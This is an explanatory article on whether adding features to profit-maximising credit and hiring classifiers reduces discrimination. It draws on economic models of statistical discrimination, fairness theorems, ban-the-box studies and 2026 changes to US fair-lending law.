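# Does giving a profit-maximising classifier more features make it less discriminatory?

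## What does it mean for a profit-maximising classifier to discriminate?

A classifier is a rule that sorts cases into categories using information about each case. Lenders, insurers and employers use classifiers to make decisions about people. A lender's classifier uses a loan application to estimate how likely the applicant is to repay, and the lender approves or refuses the loan based on that estimate. Fifty years ago, a loan officer usually made that judgement in person, according to Coots, Bartlett and colleagues in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025). Many lenders now use statistical models instead, with little or no human discretion.

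A feature is a piece of information that the model takes as input, such as income or length of time in a job. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, whose use in decisions the law restricts. A model trained without the protected attribute as an input is attribute-blind, and one trained with it is attribute-aware. A proxy is a feature, or a combination of features, that predicts the outcome at least partly because it reveals the protected attribute. In a segregated city, for example, a postcode can be a proxy for race. A feature can also correlate with race without being a proxy. Savings may differ between racial groups but predict repayment only because people with savings can cover a bad month.

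*Discrimination In The Age Of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two algorithms in such a system. The "trainer" searches past data for the rule that best meets an objective chosen by the designers. The "screener" is the resulting rule, which scores each new applicant. A classifier is profit-maximising if the trainer's objective is to earn the firm as much money as possible.

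One view is that such a rule discriminates less as the firm supplies more features. A profit-seeking lender wants an accurate prediction for each applicant, and race is at best a rough clue to whether somebody will repay, so it adds little once the model has the applicant's income, savings and payment history. The opposing view is that maximising profit means using anything that predicts repayment. If race predicts it, a model with enough features can infer race from proxies even after the lender has deleted it from the data.

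Versions of both arguments appeared recently in a dispute over American credit law. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator of consumer lending, received about 64,500 comments on a proposal to narrow its rules on credit discrimination. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) summarises them. One industry commenter wrote that lenders have every incentive to lend to all creditworthy borrowers regardless of their protected characteristics. Opponents replied that the existing rules were particularly important for automated credit models, especially those driven by AI. Both could be right about the same lender, because its model could discriminate even if the lender didn't want it to.

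### The profit threshold

Suppose that every loan has the same terms. A repaid loan earns the lender a gain G, and a default costs it a loss L. If an applicant repays with probability p, the expected profit from lending is

pG − (1 − p)L

which is positive when

p > L / (G + L).

The ratio on the right is the profit threshold. If a repaid loan earns 1 and a default costs 3, the threshold is 0.75. The lender gains 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 on average from an applicant who repays with probability 0.8, and loses 0.2 on average from one who repays with probability 0.7. In practice, lenders also adjust the interest rate. A higher rate raises G and so lowers the threshold, which is why some risky applicants get expensive loans instead of refusals.

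Nothing in the formula refers to race or sex. A lender that knew every applicant's p would hold everybody to the same threshold, but the groups could still fare very differently. Coots and colleagues imagine a lender that estimates default risk perfectly and lends to everyone whose risk is below 10% (a repayment threshold of 0.9, which maximises profit when a default loses nine times what a repaid loan gains). If risk is distributed differently in two groups, their approval rates will generally differ, and so will their default rates, because a default rate averages over all borrowers, not just those close to the threshold. Economists call this the problem of inframarginality. Because of it, neither approval rates nor default rates alone can show whether the lender held the groups to different standards.

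A lender can only estimate p, and its estimate depends on which features it has. This dependence can give a firm an interest in race that it would not otherwise have.

### Discrimination that costs money and discrimination that earns it

The economist Gary Becker analysed firms that dislike dealing with a group and will give up money to avoid it. Economists call this taste-based discrimination, and the threshold shows what it costs. Suppose a lender's managers dislike lending to group B as much as they would dislike losing an extra sum d on each loan. They will then lend to members of B only when

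p > (L + d) / (G + L).

With d = 0.4, the threshold for group B rises from 0.75 to 0.85. The lender rejects every applicant from B between those two values, even though they would have been profitable. A competitor without the distaste can lend to them and earn that profit.

Becker's argument also yields a test. If a lender prices loans accurately for risk, loans to different groups should be about equally profitable, so unusually high profits on one group suggest that the lender has been too hard on it. Coots and colleagues applied this test to about 80,000 loans from an American online lending platform. The test measures how a lender treated a group relative to its risk, but it can't identify the motive, since a model that misjudges risk can produce the same pattern as a manager who dislikes the customers.

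A decision-maker can engage in statistical discrimination without disliking any group, by using group membership to estimate something they cannot observe directly about a person. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (Patty and Penn, 2022) describes an employer who sees each applicant's sex and test score but not whether the applicant is qualified. If applicants who score 70 are more likely to be qualified in one group than in the other, an employer who cares only about hiring qualified people may set a separate pass mark for each group.

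Economists explain the underlying difference between the groups in two ways. In models that follow Edmund Phelps, the groups differ for reasons outside the employer's control, such as past discrimination or unequal incomes. In models that follow Kenneth Arrow, the groups start out identical, but employers expect less of one group. Its members then have less reason to acquire skills that employers will not reward, so the expected difference becomes real, and the statistics that show it are accurate even though employers helped to cause it.

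Profit-seeking therefore discourages taste-based discrimination, since a lender earns more by giving up a prejudice. It does not discourage statistical discrimination in the same way, because accurate inferences from group membership raise a lender's profits unless it has something better to use instead.

Kleinberg and colleagues defend algorithms largely on the first point: an algorithm has "no intrinsic preference for discrimination, and no ulterior motives." Their defence assumes that people have chosen the objective and the data well. If prejudice has distorted the recorded outcomes, a trainer that predicts those outcomes accurately will reproduce the prejudice (label bias). Even with perfect records and no prejudice, using group membership as a clue can be profitable, so extra features make the model less discriminatory only if they remove that profit.

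### Four ways to measure it

Whether they succeed depends partly on what one counts. Four measures recur in the argument:

- *Reliance on group membership* is how far the prediction changes with group when all other features are held fixed. It is zero if two applicants with identical files always get the same score.
- The *outcome gap* is the difference between groups in acceptance rate, price or pay.
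- The *error-rate gap* is the difference between groups in how often the model wrongly rejects or wrongly accepts people.
- *Calibration within groups* holds when, among people of one group given the same predicted risk, the observed rate matches the prediction. If the model gives some women a repayment probability of 80%, then 80% of those women should repay.

An invented example shows how these can differ. A lender has 1,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B, all with the same income. Of these, 900 in group A and 700 in group B would repay. The difference is due entirely to savings. In both groups, applicants with savings repay 95% of the time and those without repay 45% of the time, but 900 members of A have savings and only 500 members of B do. The lender gains 1 on a repaid loan and loses 3 on a default, so it lends when the probability of repayment is above 0.75.

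A model with income as its only feature cannot tell these people apart. It gives all 2,000 the average probability, 80%, so the lender approves everyone. If the lender adds group membership, the model predicts 90% for A and 70% for B, which puts everyone in B below the threshold. If the lender adds savings instead, it approves only the people who have savings.

| | Income only | Income and group | Income and savings |
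|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance on group membership | 0 points | 20 points | 0 points |
| Outcome gap: approval rates, A and B | 0 points (100% and 100%) | 100 points (100% and 0%) | 40 points (90% and 50%) |
| Error-rate gap: good borrowers refused, A and B | 0 points (0% and 0%) | 100 points (0% and 100%) | 27 points (5% and 32%) |
| Calibration within groups | Off by 10 points in each group | Exact | Exact |
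| Lender's profit | 400 | 600 | 1,120 |

The middle column shows statistical discrimination, where shutting out group B raises the lender's profit from 400 to 600. The model with savings earns even more, and knowing group membership would not improve it, because applicants with the same savings repay at the same rate in both groups. This illustrates the optimistic claim, since the extra feature eliminates reliance on group membership and cuts the outcome gap by more than half compared with the attribute-aware model.

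Compared with the first column, the model with savings has a calibration error of zero instead of 10 points. But the outcome gap rises from zero to 40 points, and the model refuses a third of the people in group B who would have repaid, against a twentieth in group A. Someone who worries about unequal access to credit would say that the extra feature did harm. Even the two error rates can be higher for different groups. Wrongful refusals are more common in B, but among applicants who would default, the model approves 45% of those in A and only 8% of those in B, so both kinds of error favour A.

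Much of the dispute about extra features comes from measuring discrimination in different ways. People who say that more information makes a model fairer tend to have reliance or calibration in mind, while people who say the reverse are often looking at outcomes or errors. The two groups may agree about every number. They may also be using different baselines, since the same new feature will have different effects for a lender that could otherwise use race and for one that could not. Good calibration also directly serves the lender's profit, and critics object that a definition of fairness based on it favours the firm.

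The dispute is partly empirical. Savings explained everything in the example by construction, but real features may not. Kleinberg and colleagues list five possible sources of a gap in outcomes: the explicit use of a protected attribute, the choice of objective, the choice of inputs, a failure to optimise, and real differences between groups that existed before anyone applied. More features could help with some of these but not others.

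### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is a decision intentionally based on a protected characteristic, from disparate impact, which is a disproportionate effect of a practice that is neutral on its face and lacks an adequate justification. In the table, using the model with income and group would be disparate treatment if the groups were races. The CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* bars a creditor from considering race, colour, religion, national origin or sex in any aspect of a credit transaction, even if doing so would raise profit. The savings model uses no protected attribute, but its 40-point gap in approvals is the kind of disparity that a disparate-impact claim addresses.

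A gap alone does not win such a claim. According to Coots and colleagues, writing before the law began to shift in 2026, the plaintiff must first identify a specific practice that produces a statistically significant disparity. The lender must then show that the practice is necessary for a legitimate objective, and in lending, courts have accepted only creditworthiness as sufficient. The savings model would have a strong defence because savings predict repayment so well, but a lender that charged one group more because its members had fewer banks to choose from would not have that defence.

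Patty and Penn conclude that reducing disparate treatment can worsen disparate impact, and vice versa, and that eliminating both is generally impossible. Their example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because no Black candidate would have been promoted and the city feared a disparate-impact suit. The Supreme Court held that discarding the results was itself unlawful. A lender that put race into its model to close an outcome gap would face a similar difficulty.

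The main statute on credit discrimination is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974, which the CFPB implements through Regulation B. For decades Regulation B recognised disparate-impact liability under the name "effects test". On April 22, 2026 the CFPB published a final rule, effective July 21, that removed the test. The Bureau declared that ECOA does not authorise the test because the statute's text contains no language about effects. It was also concerned that the test might push lenders to consider protected characteristics to avoid liability.

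Under the amended rule, the CFPB reads ECOA as prohibiting facially neutral criteria only when they function as proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" based on protected characteristics. A lender who picks postcodes in order to exclude Black applicants is still liable. But the rule does not appear to apply if training selects the same postcodes because they raise predicted profit and nobody at the firm intended the exclusion.

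The courts may not accept that reading. The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA covers disparate impact, and commenters on the rule noted that one federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, has held that it does. Fair-housing groups and two firms sued in Washington in May 2026. They did not ask the judge to suspend the rule while the case proceeds, and written arguments run until January 12, 2027, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second suit on October 29, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026), a press release from one of the organisations representing the plaintiffs. Other federal enforcers have moved in the CFPB's direction. The Federal Trade Commission announced on August 7 that it would stop bringing disparate-impact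 cases, though it will still pursue disparate treatment under ECOA, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement* (2026).

Lenders can still face disparate-impact claims. Mortgages also fall under the Fair Housing Act, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that this statute permits such claims. The federal housing department proposed in January 2026 to rescind its disparate-impact regulation, but Georgetown Law's *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* notes that the statute's protections would remain and courts would interpret them. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) points to New York and Illinois, where courts and state agencies have read fair-lending statutes to allow disparate-impact claims. It adds that private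 plaintiffs can still argue for disparate impact under ECOA, because judges need not defer to the CFPB. New Jersey has a new disparate-impact rule, which the Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down, according to Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*. As of late 2026, a lender's legal risk from using a neutral model with unequal outcomes therefore depends on the type of loan and the borrower's state.

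## Why might better information make group membership irrelevant?

If knowing an applicant's race doesn't raise a lender's profit, the lender has no commercial reason to use it, even where that is legal. The optimistic argument is that, with enough other information, no profit-maximising firm would gain from knowing a person's group.

*The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism* (Phelps, 1972) explains when group membership is useful to an employer with no distaste for anyone. Such an employer will favour white or male applicants if it believes they are better qualified on average and learning about each applicant individually costs too much. Phelps compares the employer to a traveller in a strange town who expects the hotel restaurant to be worse than one outside more often than not. If finding out about each restaurant is too much trouble, it makes sense for the traveller always to eat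 out, even though the hotel would sometimes have been better. If individual information becomes cheap, the employer no longer has a reason to discriminate.

### Screening off

Let X stand for an applicant's features, A for the applicant's group and Y for the outcome, with Y = 1 if the applicant repays. The features screen off group membership when Y is independent of A given X:

P(Y = 1 | X = x, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | X = x)

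for every group a and every set of feature values x that occurs in that group. Two applicants with the same features then have the same chance of repaying, whichever groups they belong to.

The groups can still differ in their features, as they did in the savings example. That example also shows that screening off does not require accurate prediction. The lender did not know which 5% of savers would default, and needed to know only what made the groups differ.

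The expected profit on a loan depends on the applicant only through the probability of repayment, written p(x, a) for a person with features x in group a. If the features screen off group membership, meaning that group membership doesn't help predict repayment once the features are known, then p(x, a) is the same for every group for any given x. The lender therefore makes the same decisions and earns the same profit with or without knowing the applicant's group.

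In practice the features may screen off group membership only roughly. Ignoring group then lowers a lender's expected profit on an applicant only if p(x, a) and the average p(x) fall on opposite sides of the profit threshold. The loss is at most (G + L) times the difference between them, where G is again the gain from a repaid loan and L the loss from a default. With G = 1 and L = 3, a difference of one percentage point costs the lender no more than 0.04 per applicant, or 4% of what it gains from a repaid loan. The lender therefore has less to gain from using race as the features improve, and a modest legal risk could outweigh the remaining gain.

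But a lender that sets interest rates cares whether an applicant would accept a high rate, as well as whether they would repay. If members of one group have fewer banks to choose from, knowing an applicant's group can raise profit even when it doesn't improve the prediction of repayment. Group membership becomes irrelevant only if, given the other features, it adds no information about any outcome that affects the firm's earnings.

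### An employer with a noisy test

Phelps also gave a model of what happens when information is good but imperfect, and Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, developed it. An employer wants to know a worker's skill but can observe only test scores, each of which equals the worker's skill plus random noise. Within each group, skill follows a normal distribution with variance Vs. The noise is also normal, with mean zero and variance Ve. If the worker has taken n independent tests, the employer's best estimate is a weighted average:

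estimate = (1 − w) × group mean + w × worker's average score

where

w = n·Vs / (n·Vs + Ve).

The employer uses the group mean because a high score usually reflects both skill and luck. Suppose the mean skill is 60 in group A and 50 in group B, and both variances are 100. A score of 70 is 10 points above the mean for A and 20 above the mean for B. A skill of 70 is rarer in B, so the employer attributes more of a B applicant's score to luck. With more tests, luck affects the overall result less, and w, the weight on the scores, rises towards 1.

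The table follows two workers, one from each group, who both have an average score of 70.

| Number of scores | Weight on the worker's own score | Estimate for worker in A | Estimate for worker in B | Gap between the two workers | Gap between the groups' average estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 65 | 60 | 5 | 10 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 68 | 66 | 2 | 10 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 69 | 68 | 1 | 10 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 69.9 | 69.8 | 0.1 | 10 |

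The effect of group membership on estimated skill falls from 5 points to 1 as the employer goes from one test score to nine, and would reach zero only with perfect information. The employer in Patty and Penn's example, who sets a separate pass mark for each group, would move the marks closer together. To hire everyone with an estimated skill of at least 60 after one test, the employer must require a score of 60 from members of A and 70 from members of B. After nine tests, the pass mark for B drops to about 61.

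More tests also reduce the benefit of knowing someone's group. Suppose the groups are the same size and another employer ignores group membership, fitting one line to predict everyone's skill from their scores. After one test, this employer's average squared error is 55.6, against 50 for an employer who uses group membership. After nine tests, the errors are 10.2 and 10, so an employer with nine informative scores would gain very little by illegally using group membership.

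The last column of the table does not change at all. Noise averages out over a whole group, so the average score in B is 50 and the average estimate is also 50, whatever the weight. If employers pay workers according to their estimated skill, the outcome gap in pay stays at 10 points however many tests they use. (Hiring rates can change, because the share of a group above a cutoff also depends on how widely its estimates are spread.)

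Better information does change how pay is distributed within group B. A member of B whose true skill is 70 receives an average estimate of 60 after one test and 68 after nine. For a member whose true skill is 40, the average estimate falls from 45 to 41. The employer's ignorance had been lowering the skilled worker's pay and raising the unskilled worker's. More tests would therefore be a large improvement to someone who objects to discrimination because it denies able people what they have earned, but no improvement to someone concerned with average pay.

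Phelps disagreed with Aigner and Cain about whether the model describes discrimination. Phelps wrote that discrimination damages its victims no less when it is statistical. Aigner and Cain said that the model does not describe discrimination, because each group's average pay matches its average productivity. They argued that if groups with different average skill received the same pay for the same score, the more productive group would lose out. They attributed the difference in skill mainly to discrimination before people start work, such as in schooling. But they also found it "profoundly disturbing" that two equally able workers would receive different pay on average because of their groups, and they expected this inequality to decline as employers learned more.

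The model assumes the 10-point difference in skill but doesn't explain it, so Fang and Moro (2010), in *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action*, consider the case of unequal averages theoretically uninteresting. Their survey also describes models in which workers choose how much skill to acquire, and these offer a more ambitious version of the optimistic argument. A worker who improves by 10 points can expect 5 points' worth of extra pay with one test and 9 points' worth with nine. In a model by Lundberg and Startz, workers invest in skill in proportion to the weight given to test scores.

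Better measurement could even remove the original difference between groups if low expectations caused it. In Kenneth Arrow's account, employers use race as a clue only because they must pay to find out whether a worker is skilled. If they could find out for free, skilled members of a distrusted group would get the same rewards as other skilled workers, so the group would have the same reason to train as anyone else. But the difference would take time to disappear, and better measurement would not remove it if the cause was worse schools.

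### Do employers rely less on such clues as they learn?

An employer learns about a worker over the years by watching their performance. Altonji and Pierret (2001) used this to test the theory in *Employer Learning and Statistical Discrimination*. They studied about 21,000 wage observations, up to 1992, for 2,976 white and Black American men from a national survey that began in 1979. The survey recorded each man's schooling, which an employer can easily observe, and his score on the Armed Forces Qualification Test (AFQT), which employers generally did not have.

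If employers start by judging young men on their schooling, early wages should follow schooling closely and AFQT scores hardly at all. As employers see who does good work, wages should follow the scores more closely. Because employers' early guesses are right on average, the link between schooling and pay would not change with experience if it were measured alone. The apparent effect of schooling shrinks only when the analysis also allows the effect of AFQT scores to grow with experience.

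The results fit the theory. A higher AFQT score made essentially no difference to new workers' pay, but after ten years, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 7% more pay. Over the same period, the effect of an extra year of schooling on pay fell from about 8.6% to 6.1%, although this decline was just short of conventional statistical significance. A sibling's wage, another sign of ability that employers could not easily observe, also became a stronger predictor of pay as workers gained experience.

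Training is another possible explanation, since employers may train their more able workers. But if better-educated workers also receive more training, the effect of schooling should have risen with experience, and it fell. The training data were poor, and Altonji and Pierret concluded that both learning and training probably played a part. Employers may also learn quickly. In *The Speed of Employer Learning*, Lange (2007) estimated that their initial errors about a worker shrink by half within three years.

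The findings for race were different. Comparing Black and white men with the same schooling and AFQT scores, Altonji and Pierret estimated a pay gap of about zero for new workers, which widened by about 12% of pay over ten years. When they allowed the effect of AFQT scores to grow with experience, the widening shrank to about 8% and was no longer statistically significant. If employers had made full use of race as a clue, Black men would have started on lower pay, and the gap in this second analysis would have narrowed with experience.

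They interpreted this as evidence of little or no statistical discrimination by race in wages. If employers obey the law and ignore race, a racial difference in skills that they cannot observe at first will affect pay only as they learn about each worker. The same happens with the employer in the worked example who ignores group. After one test, this employer's average estimates for the two groups are only 5.6 points apart, because the single line pulls everyone's estimate towards the overall average of 55. After nine tests, they are 9.2 points apart. Better information widens the outcome gap when an employer ignores group membership, but leaves the gap unchanged when the employer has been using it.

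This interpretation is less secure than the finding on schooling. The estimate of zero for new workers has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way, so it does not rule out a substantial initial gap. Discrimination could also cause the later widening, for example if Black men had less access to training and mentors or met more prejudice in senior jobs. The study also covers only wages, so it would not show how employers treated applicants they rejected because of race. Those employers would learn nothing more about the people they turned away.

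The study therefore supports the general mechanism, in which decision-makers rely less on an easily observed clue as they get better information. It does not show that employers stopped using race as a clue, because it found little sign that they were using race to set wages in the first place.

### What the argument assumes

The employer in the model knows the true average skill of each group. Aigner and Cain defended this assumption by arguing that an employer who overrates one group will overpay its members and lose business to rivals with more accurate beliefs. They acknowledged that this argument fails if all current and potential employers make the same mistake. Mistaken beliefs do occur, and *Misperception and Informativeness in Statistical Discrimination* (Escudé, Onuchic and colleagues, 2026) shows that new information can then change a group's average pay as well as how pay is distributed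 within the group.

The worked example also assumes that scores are equally informative in both groups. Aigner and Cain themselves doubted this, citing evidence that the Scholastic Aptitude Test predicted college grades less reliably for Black students than for white students. A noisier test makes w smaller, so employers put more weight on the group mean and less on the individual's score.

An employer can correct a test that is biased by a constant amount, which limits the harm it does. If the test marks everyone in group B 5 points too low, an employer who compares scores with later performance will discover the error and can add the points back. But the employer needs to know who belongs to group B and needs performance records free of label bias.

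For a firm with many features, the most important assumption is that each one adds independent information. Suppose that half of the noise variance in the worked example is common to all of a worker's tests, perhaps because familiarity with one kind of question helps on all of them. Nine tests then leave a gap of 3.6 points between workers with the same average score, instead of 1 point, and even an unlimited number of tests would leave a gap of 3.3. Similarly, a lender with hundreds of variables from the same credit file could still be left with a gap between groups if none of those variables records the savings or family support that explains why the groups repay at different rates.

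Firms must also be willing to collect the information. Altonji and Pierret estimated that a worker who believed he was one standard deviation above average on the AFQT would give up a substantial part of his first year's salary to take the test and prove it. They left open why so few employers used such tests when the results seemed so valuable.

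## Does leaving features out give a firm a reason to use group membership?

Firms often leave out features because short scoring rules are easier to explain, extra data costs money, or the law forbids certain questions. In *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2019) prove that leaving features out can give a firm a reason to use group membership against the worse-off group, even if the firm had no use for that information before.

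### The model

Each applicant belongs to an advantaged group, A, or a disadvantaged group, D, and has features x and productivity f(x). Productivity stands for whatever the firm wants, such as repayment or good work. It depends on x alone, so group membership adds no information about productivity once all the features are known.

The groups differ in how often their members have the valuable features. Let µ(x, A) be the share of all applicants who have features x and belong to A, and define µ(x, D) in the same way. The disadvantage condition is that whenever f(x) > f(x′),

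µ(x, A) / µ(x, D) > µ(x′, A) / µ(x′, D).

The ratio of A's members to D's members therefore rises with every increase in productivity. Statisticians call this likelihood-ratio dominance, which is a stronger condition than A being more productive on average.

A simple rule sorts applicants into cells. Each cell fixes the values of some features and ignores the rest, so one cell might contain everyone with a degree and no work experience. Rules that use only a few features work this way, and so do decision trees, which sort applicants with a short series of questions. Everyone in a cell gets the same score, the average productivity of the people in it. The firm admits applicants from the highest-scoring cell downwards until it has filled its places, and chooses at random within the last cell.

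Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare rules at a fixed admission rate, which is the proportion of applicants the firm accepts. A rule's efficiency is the average productivity of the people admitted, and its equity is the share of places that goes to D. One rule strictly improves on another if it does at least as well on both measures at every admission rate, and better on both at some rate.

### A college that stops reading essays

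Their informal example is a college that stops reading admissions essays. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people apply from each group and that an applicant is worth 1 to the college with a strong essay and 0 without one. Strong essays come from 600 applicants in A and 300 in D. The college has 900 places, so it admits 45% of applicants.

| Rule | Places for D | D's share of places | Average value of those admitted |
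|---|---|---|---|
| Admit at random | 450 | 50% | 0.45 |
| Use group membership only | 0 | 0% | 0.60 |
| Read the essays | 300 | 33% | 1.00 |
| Admit D's strong essays first, then the rest at random | about 547 | about 61% | about 0.57 |

A college that reads the essays gains nothing by also using group membership, because a strong essay is worth the same whoever wrote it. If it stops reading them, group membership becomes useful, because an applicant from A is worth 0.60 on average and one from D only 0.30. A college that cares only about quality would then fill every place from A. The 300 people in D with strong essays would lose their places because the college no longer reads what they wrote.

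### Why the incentive appears

Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that the same thing happens with any rule that ignores group membership and puts applicants of different productivity in one cell. Take such a cell. Let aᵢ be the proportion of its A members who have productivity yᵢ, and let dᵢ be the corresponding proportion for D. By the disadvantage condition, aᵢ/dᵢ rises with yᵢ. Each set of proportions adds up to 1, so the ratio must start below 1 and end above it. There is therefore some productivity level c below which D is over-represented and above which A is. The difference between the two groups' averages in the cell is

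Σ aᵢyᵢ − Σ dᵢyᵢ = Σ (aᵢ − dᵢ)(yᵢ − c).

Subtracting c doesn't change the sum, because the differences aᵢ − dᵢ add up to zero. Both factors are positive above c and negative below it, so the sum is positive. Among applicants with the same score, those from A are therefore more productive on average.

A firm that learns each applicant's group can split the cell and rank the A half above the D half. Splitting every such cell raises efficiency at some admission rates and lowers equity at some. It never lowers efficiency or raises equity at any rate. A lender with a profit threshold instead of a fixed number of places gains from splitting a cell only if the threshold lies between the two halves' averages, as it did in the savings example when the lender knew only income.

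Group membership can even be more useful to the firm than a feature that directly affects productivity. Suppose that workers are productive if they have at least two of three skills, and that each skill is independently present in 90% of group A and 10% of group D. Suppose also that the firm hires half of all applicants and can check only one thing about each. If it checks for one of the skills, 91% of its recruits will be productive. If it checks group membership instead, 97% will be. Kleinberg and Mullainathan use an example of this kind to show that a firm can prefer group membership to a relevant feature, but they leave open how common this is.

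The incentive can also favour the group with the lower average. In another of their examples, average productivity is 0.182 in A and 0.174 in D. More people in A have the feature that matters most, but among people who are alike on that feature, D's members are more likely to have a second useful one. A firm that sees only the main feature would therefore gain by using group membership in D's favour. Among applicants with the main feature, it would predict productivity of 0.825 for D and 0.72 for A, and among those without it, 0.05 for D and 0.047 for A. This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison between two groups reverses within categories, and the disadvantage condition rules it out. With real data, a firm therefore cannot tell from the groups' averages alone which group an omitted feature will hurt.

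### Why a better rule always exists

The other theorem is that for every simple rule that mixes applicants of different productivity, some more complex rule strictly improves on it. In the essay example, admitting D applicants with strong essays first, instead of admitting at random, raises D's share from 50% to about 61% and average value from 0.45 to about 0.57.

The proof builds the better rule by moving a few applicants up the ranking. If a cell contains both groups, it includes members of D who have the best combination of features found in that cell. The firm can take some of them out of the cell and score them at their true productivity. This raises efficiency because they are more productive than the cell's average, and it raises equity because they all belong to D.

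A rule that already separates the groups in every cell with mixed productivity is harder to improve. Kleinberg and Mullainathan show that, under the disadvantage condition, such a rule must give some applicant from A a higher score than an applicant from D with identical features. If the true productivity they share is at least as high as the A applicant's score, the firm should move the D applicant up. If it is no higher than the D applicant's score, the firm should move the A applicant down. If it lies between the two scores, the firm should score both applicants at their true productivity.

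The firm may have to use a lottery to move only some of the people with a given set of features, so that the rest of the ranking stays in order. In one of the paper's examples, no improvement is possible without such a lottery. A firm might find it hard to explain to two identical applicants why only one of them moved up.

The better rule may also face a legal obstacle, because it may favour D's applicants because of their group. In the essay example, a college that must ignore group membership cannot improve on random admission by both measures. Two-thirds of the strong essays come from A and nearly two-thirds of the weak ones come from D, so admitting applicants with strong essays in place of those with weak ones raises quality but reduces the number of places that go to D. Kleinberg and Mullainathan point out that selectors are often allowed to consider some kinds of disadvantage, such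 as where somebody grew up. But an American lender is not allowed to consider race, even to help a disadvantaged group.

Under the theorem, some rule beats the simple one on both average value and equity, but that rule need not use every feature, and adding a feature can lower equity. Reading the essays more than doubles average value compared with random admission, but cuts D's share from 50% to 33%. The paper's main worked example has the same pattern. In it, only people with two qualifications are productive. In group A, 90% have the first and 80% have the second, while in group D the figures are 10% and 20%. If the firm admits 37% of applicants and checks only the first qualification, D gets 10% of the places. If it checks both, D gets less than 3%.

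Agarwal, in *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Interpretability in Machine Learning*, objects to measuring fairness by D's share of places, because a perfectly accurate rule can then look unfair. Agarwal instead counts errors, with rejecting good applicants from D weighted at least as heavily as rejecting good ones from A, and accepting bad applicants from A at least as heavily as accepting bad ones from D. Reading the essays is perfectly fair by this measure at a 45% admission rate, because the college makes no mistakes. Agarwal proves that for any simplification that ignores group, some more complex rule is still both fairer and more accurate. The proof does not need the disadvantage condition.

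The theorems also do not cover linear scores, which add up weighted features as a traditional credit scorecard does. Kleinberg and Mullainathan leave that case open. The theorems further assume that group membership would be irrelevant if the firm had every feature. However, a firm can have the same incentive to use group membership without choosing to leave features out, because any real data set omits something that affects the outcome.

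### When employers lose a question

Laws that stop employers asking certain questions provide a rough test of the incentive. The best known are "ban the box" laws, named after the tick box on application forms that asks about criminal records. By 2021, 37 American states and about 150 cities and counties had some version (Kaestner and Wang, 2024, *Ban-the-Box Laws*). Most delay the question instead of banning it, so an employer can still run a background check later. Supporters hoped the laws would help people with records and narrow racial gaps in employment, since Black men are much more likely than white men to have been in prison.

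Agan and Starr (2018), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, ran a field experiment on ban-the-box laws. They sent about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City before and after the laws took effect there in 2015, using names to signal race, as Princeton Alumni Weekly describes. They assigned race and criminal record at random, so other differences between applicants cannot explain the results.

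Employers that asked about criminal records called back 8.2% of applicants with a record and 13.4% of those without, according to J-PAL's *Examining Employer Race-based Discrimination Before and After Ban the Box*. Before the ban-the-box laws, companies that went on to remove the question called back white applicants only slightly more often than Black applicants, a gap of about 0.8 percentage points. *The Unintended Consequences of "Ban the Box"* (Doleac and Hansen, 2018) reports that this gap grew about six-fold after the laws took effect.

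According to Doleac and Hansen's summary of the experiment, employers seemed to assume after the laws that white applicants had no record, so white men with records benefited most. Black applicants got callbacks at a rate between the earlier rates for people with and without records. The change therefore helped Black men with records and hurt those without them, much as the college's decision hurt the people in D with strong essays.

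This is good evidence that some employers use race more when they know less about applicants. But it covers only callbacks in two places. An employer who interviews fewer Black applicants might still hire as many of them, and people one firm turns away may find work at another.

Doleac and Hansen studied employment itself, using the Current Population Survey (CPS), a monthly government survey, from 2004 to 2014. They compared changes in employment in places that adopted a law with changes elsewhere, focusing on men aged 25 to 34 without a college degree. After a law took effect, employment in this group fell by 3.4 percentage points (5.1%) among Black men and by 2.3 points among Hispanic men, though the estimate for Hispanic men was only marginally significant.

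The pattern fitted statistical discrimination. The fall was larger when national unemployment was high and employers had plenty of other applicants. It was smaller for Black men in places where they made up more of the population and would have been harder for employers to avoid. Older Black men without degrees, who were less likely to have been in prison recently, became more likely to have jobs, which a general dislike of Black workers would not explain.

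Later work has made the employment estimates look less reliable. Burton and Wasser (2025), in *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box*, corrected mistakes in how the original data recorded the laws, and the CPS results barely changed. But in the American Community Survey, which has a much larger sample, they found no detectable effect. The difference between the two surveys' estimates was statistically significant, and neither the make-up of the samples nor the survey weights seemed to explain it.

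Kaestner and Wang extended the CPS analysis to 2019, by which time many more laws covered private employers. They found no systematic effect over the whole period. For young Black men, employment fell by 3 to 4 points under the laws between 2004 and 2014, much as Doleac and Hansen found, and then rose by 2 points between 2014 and 2019. A tighter labour market in the later years might explain the reversal. Kaestner and Wang also suspect that the earlier fall was spurious, because it came mostly from laws that covered only state government jobs, and those laws' apparent effect was implausibly large.

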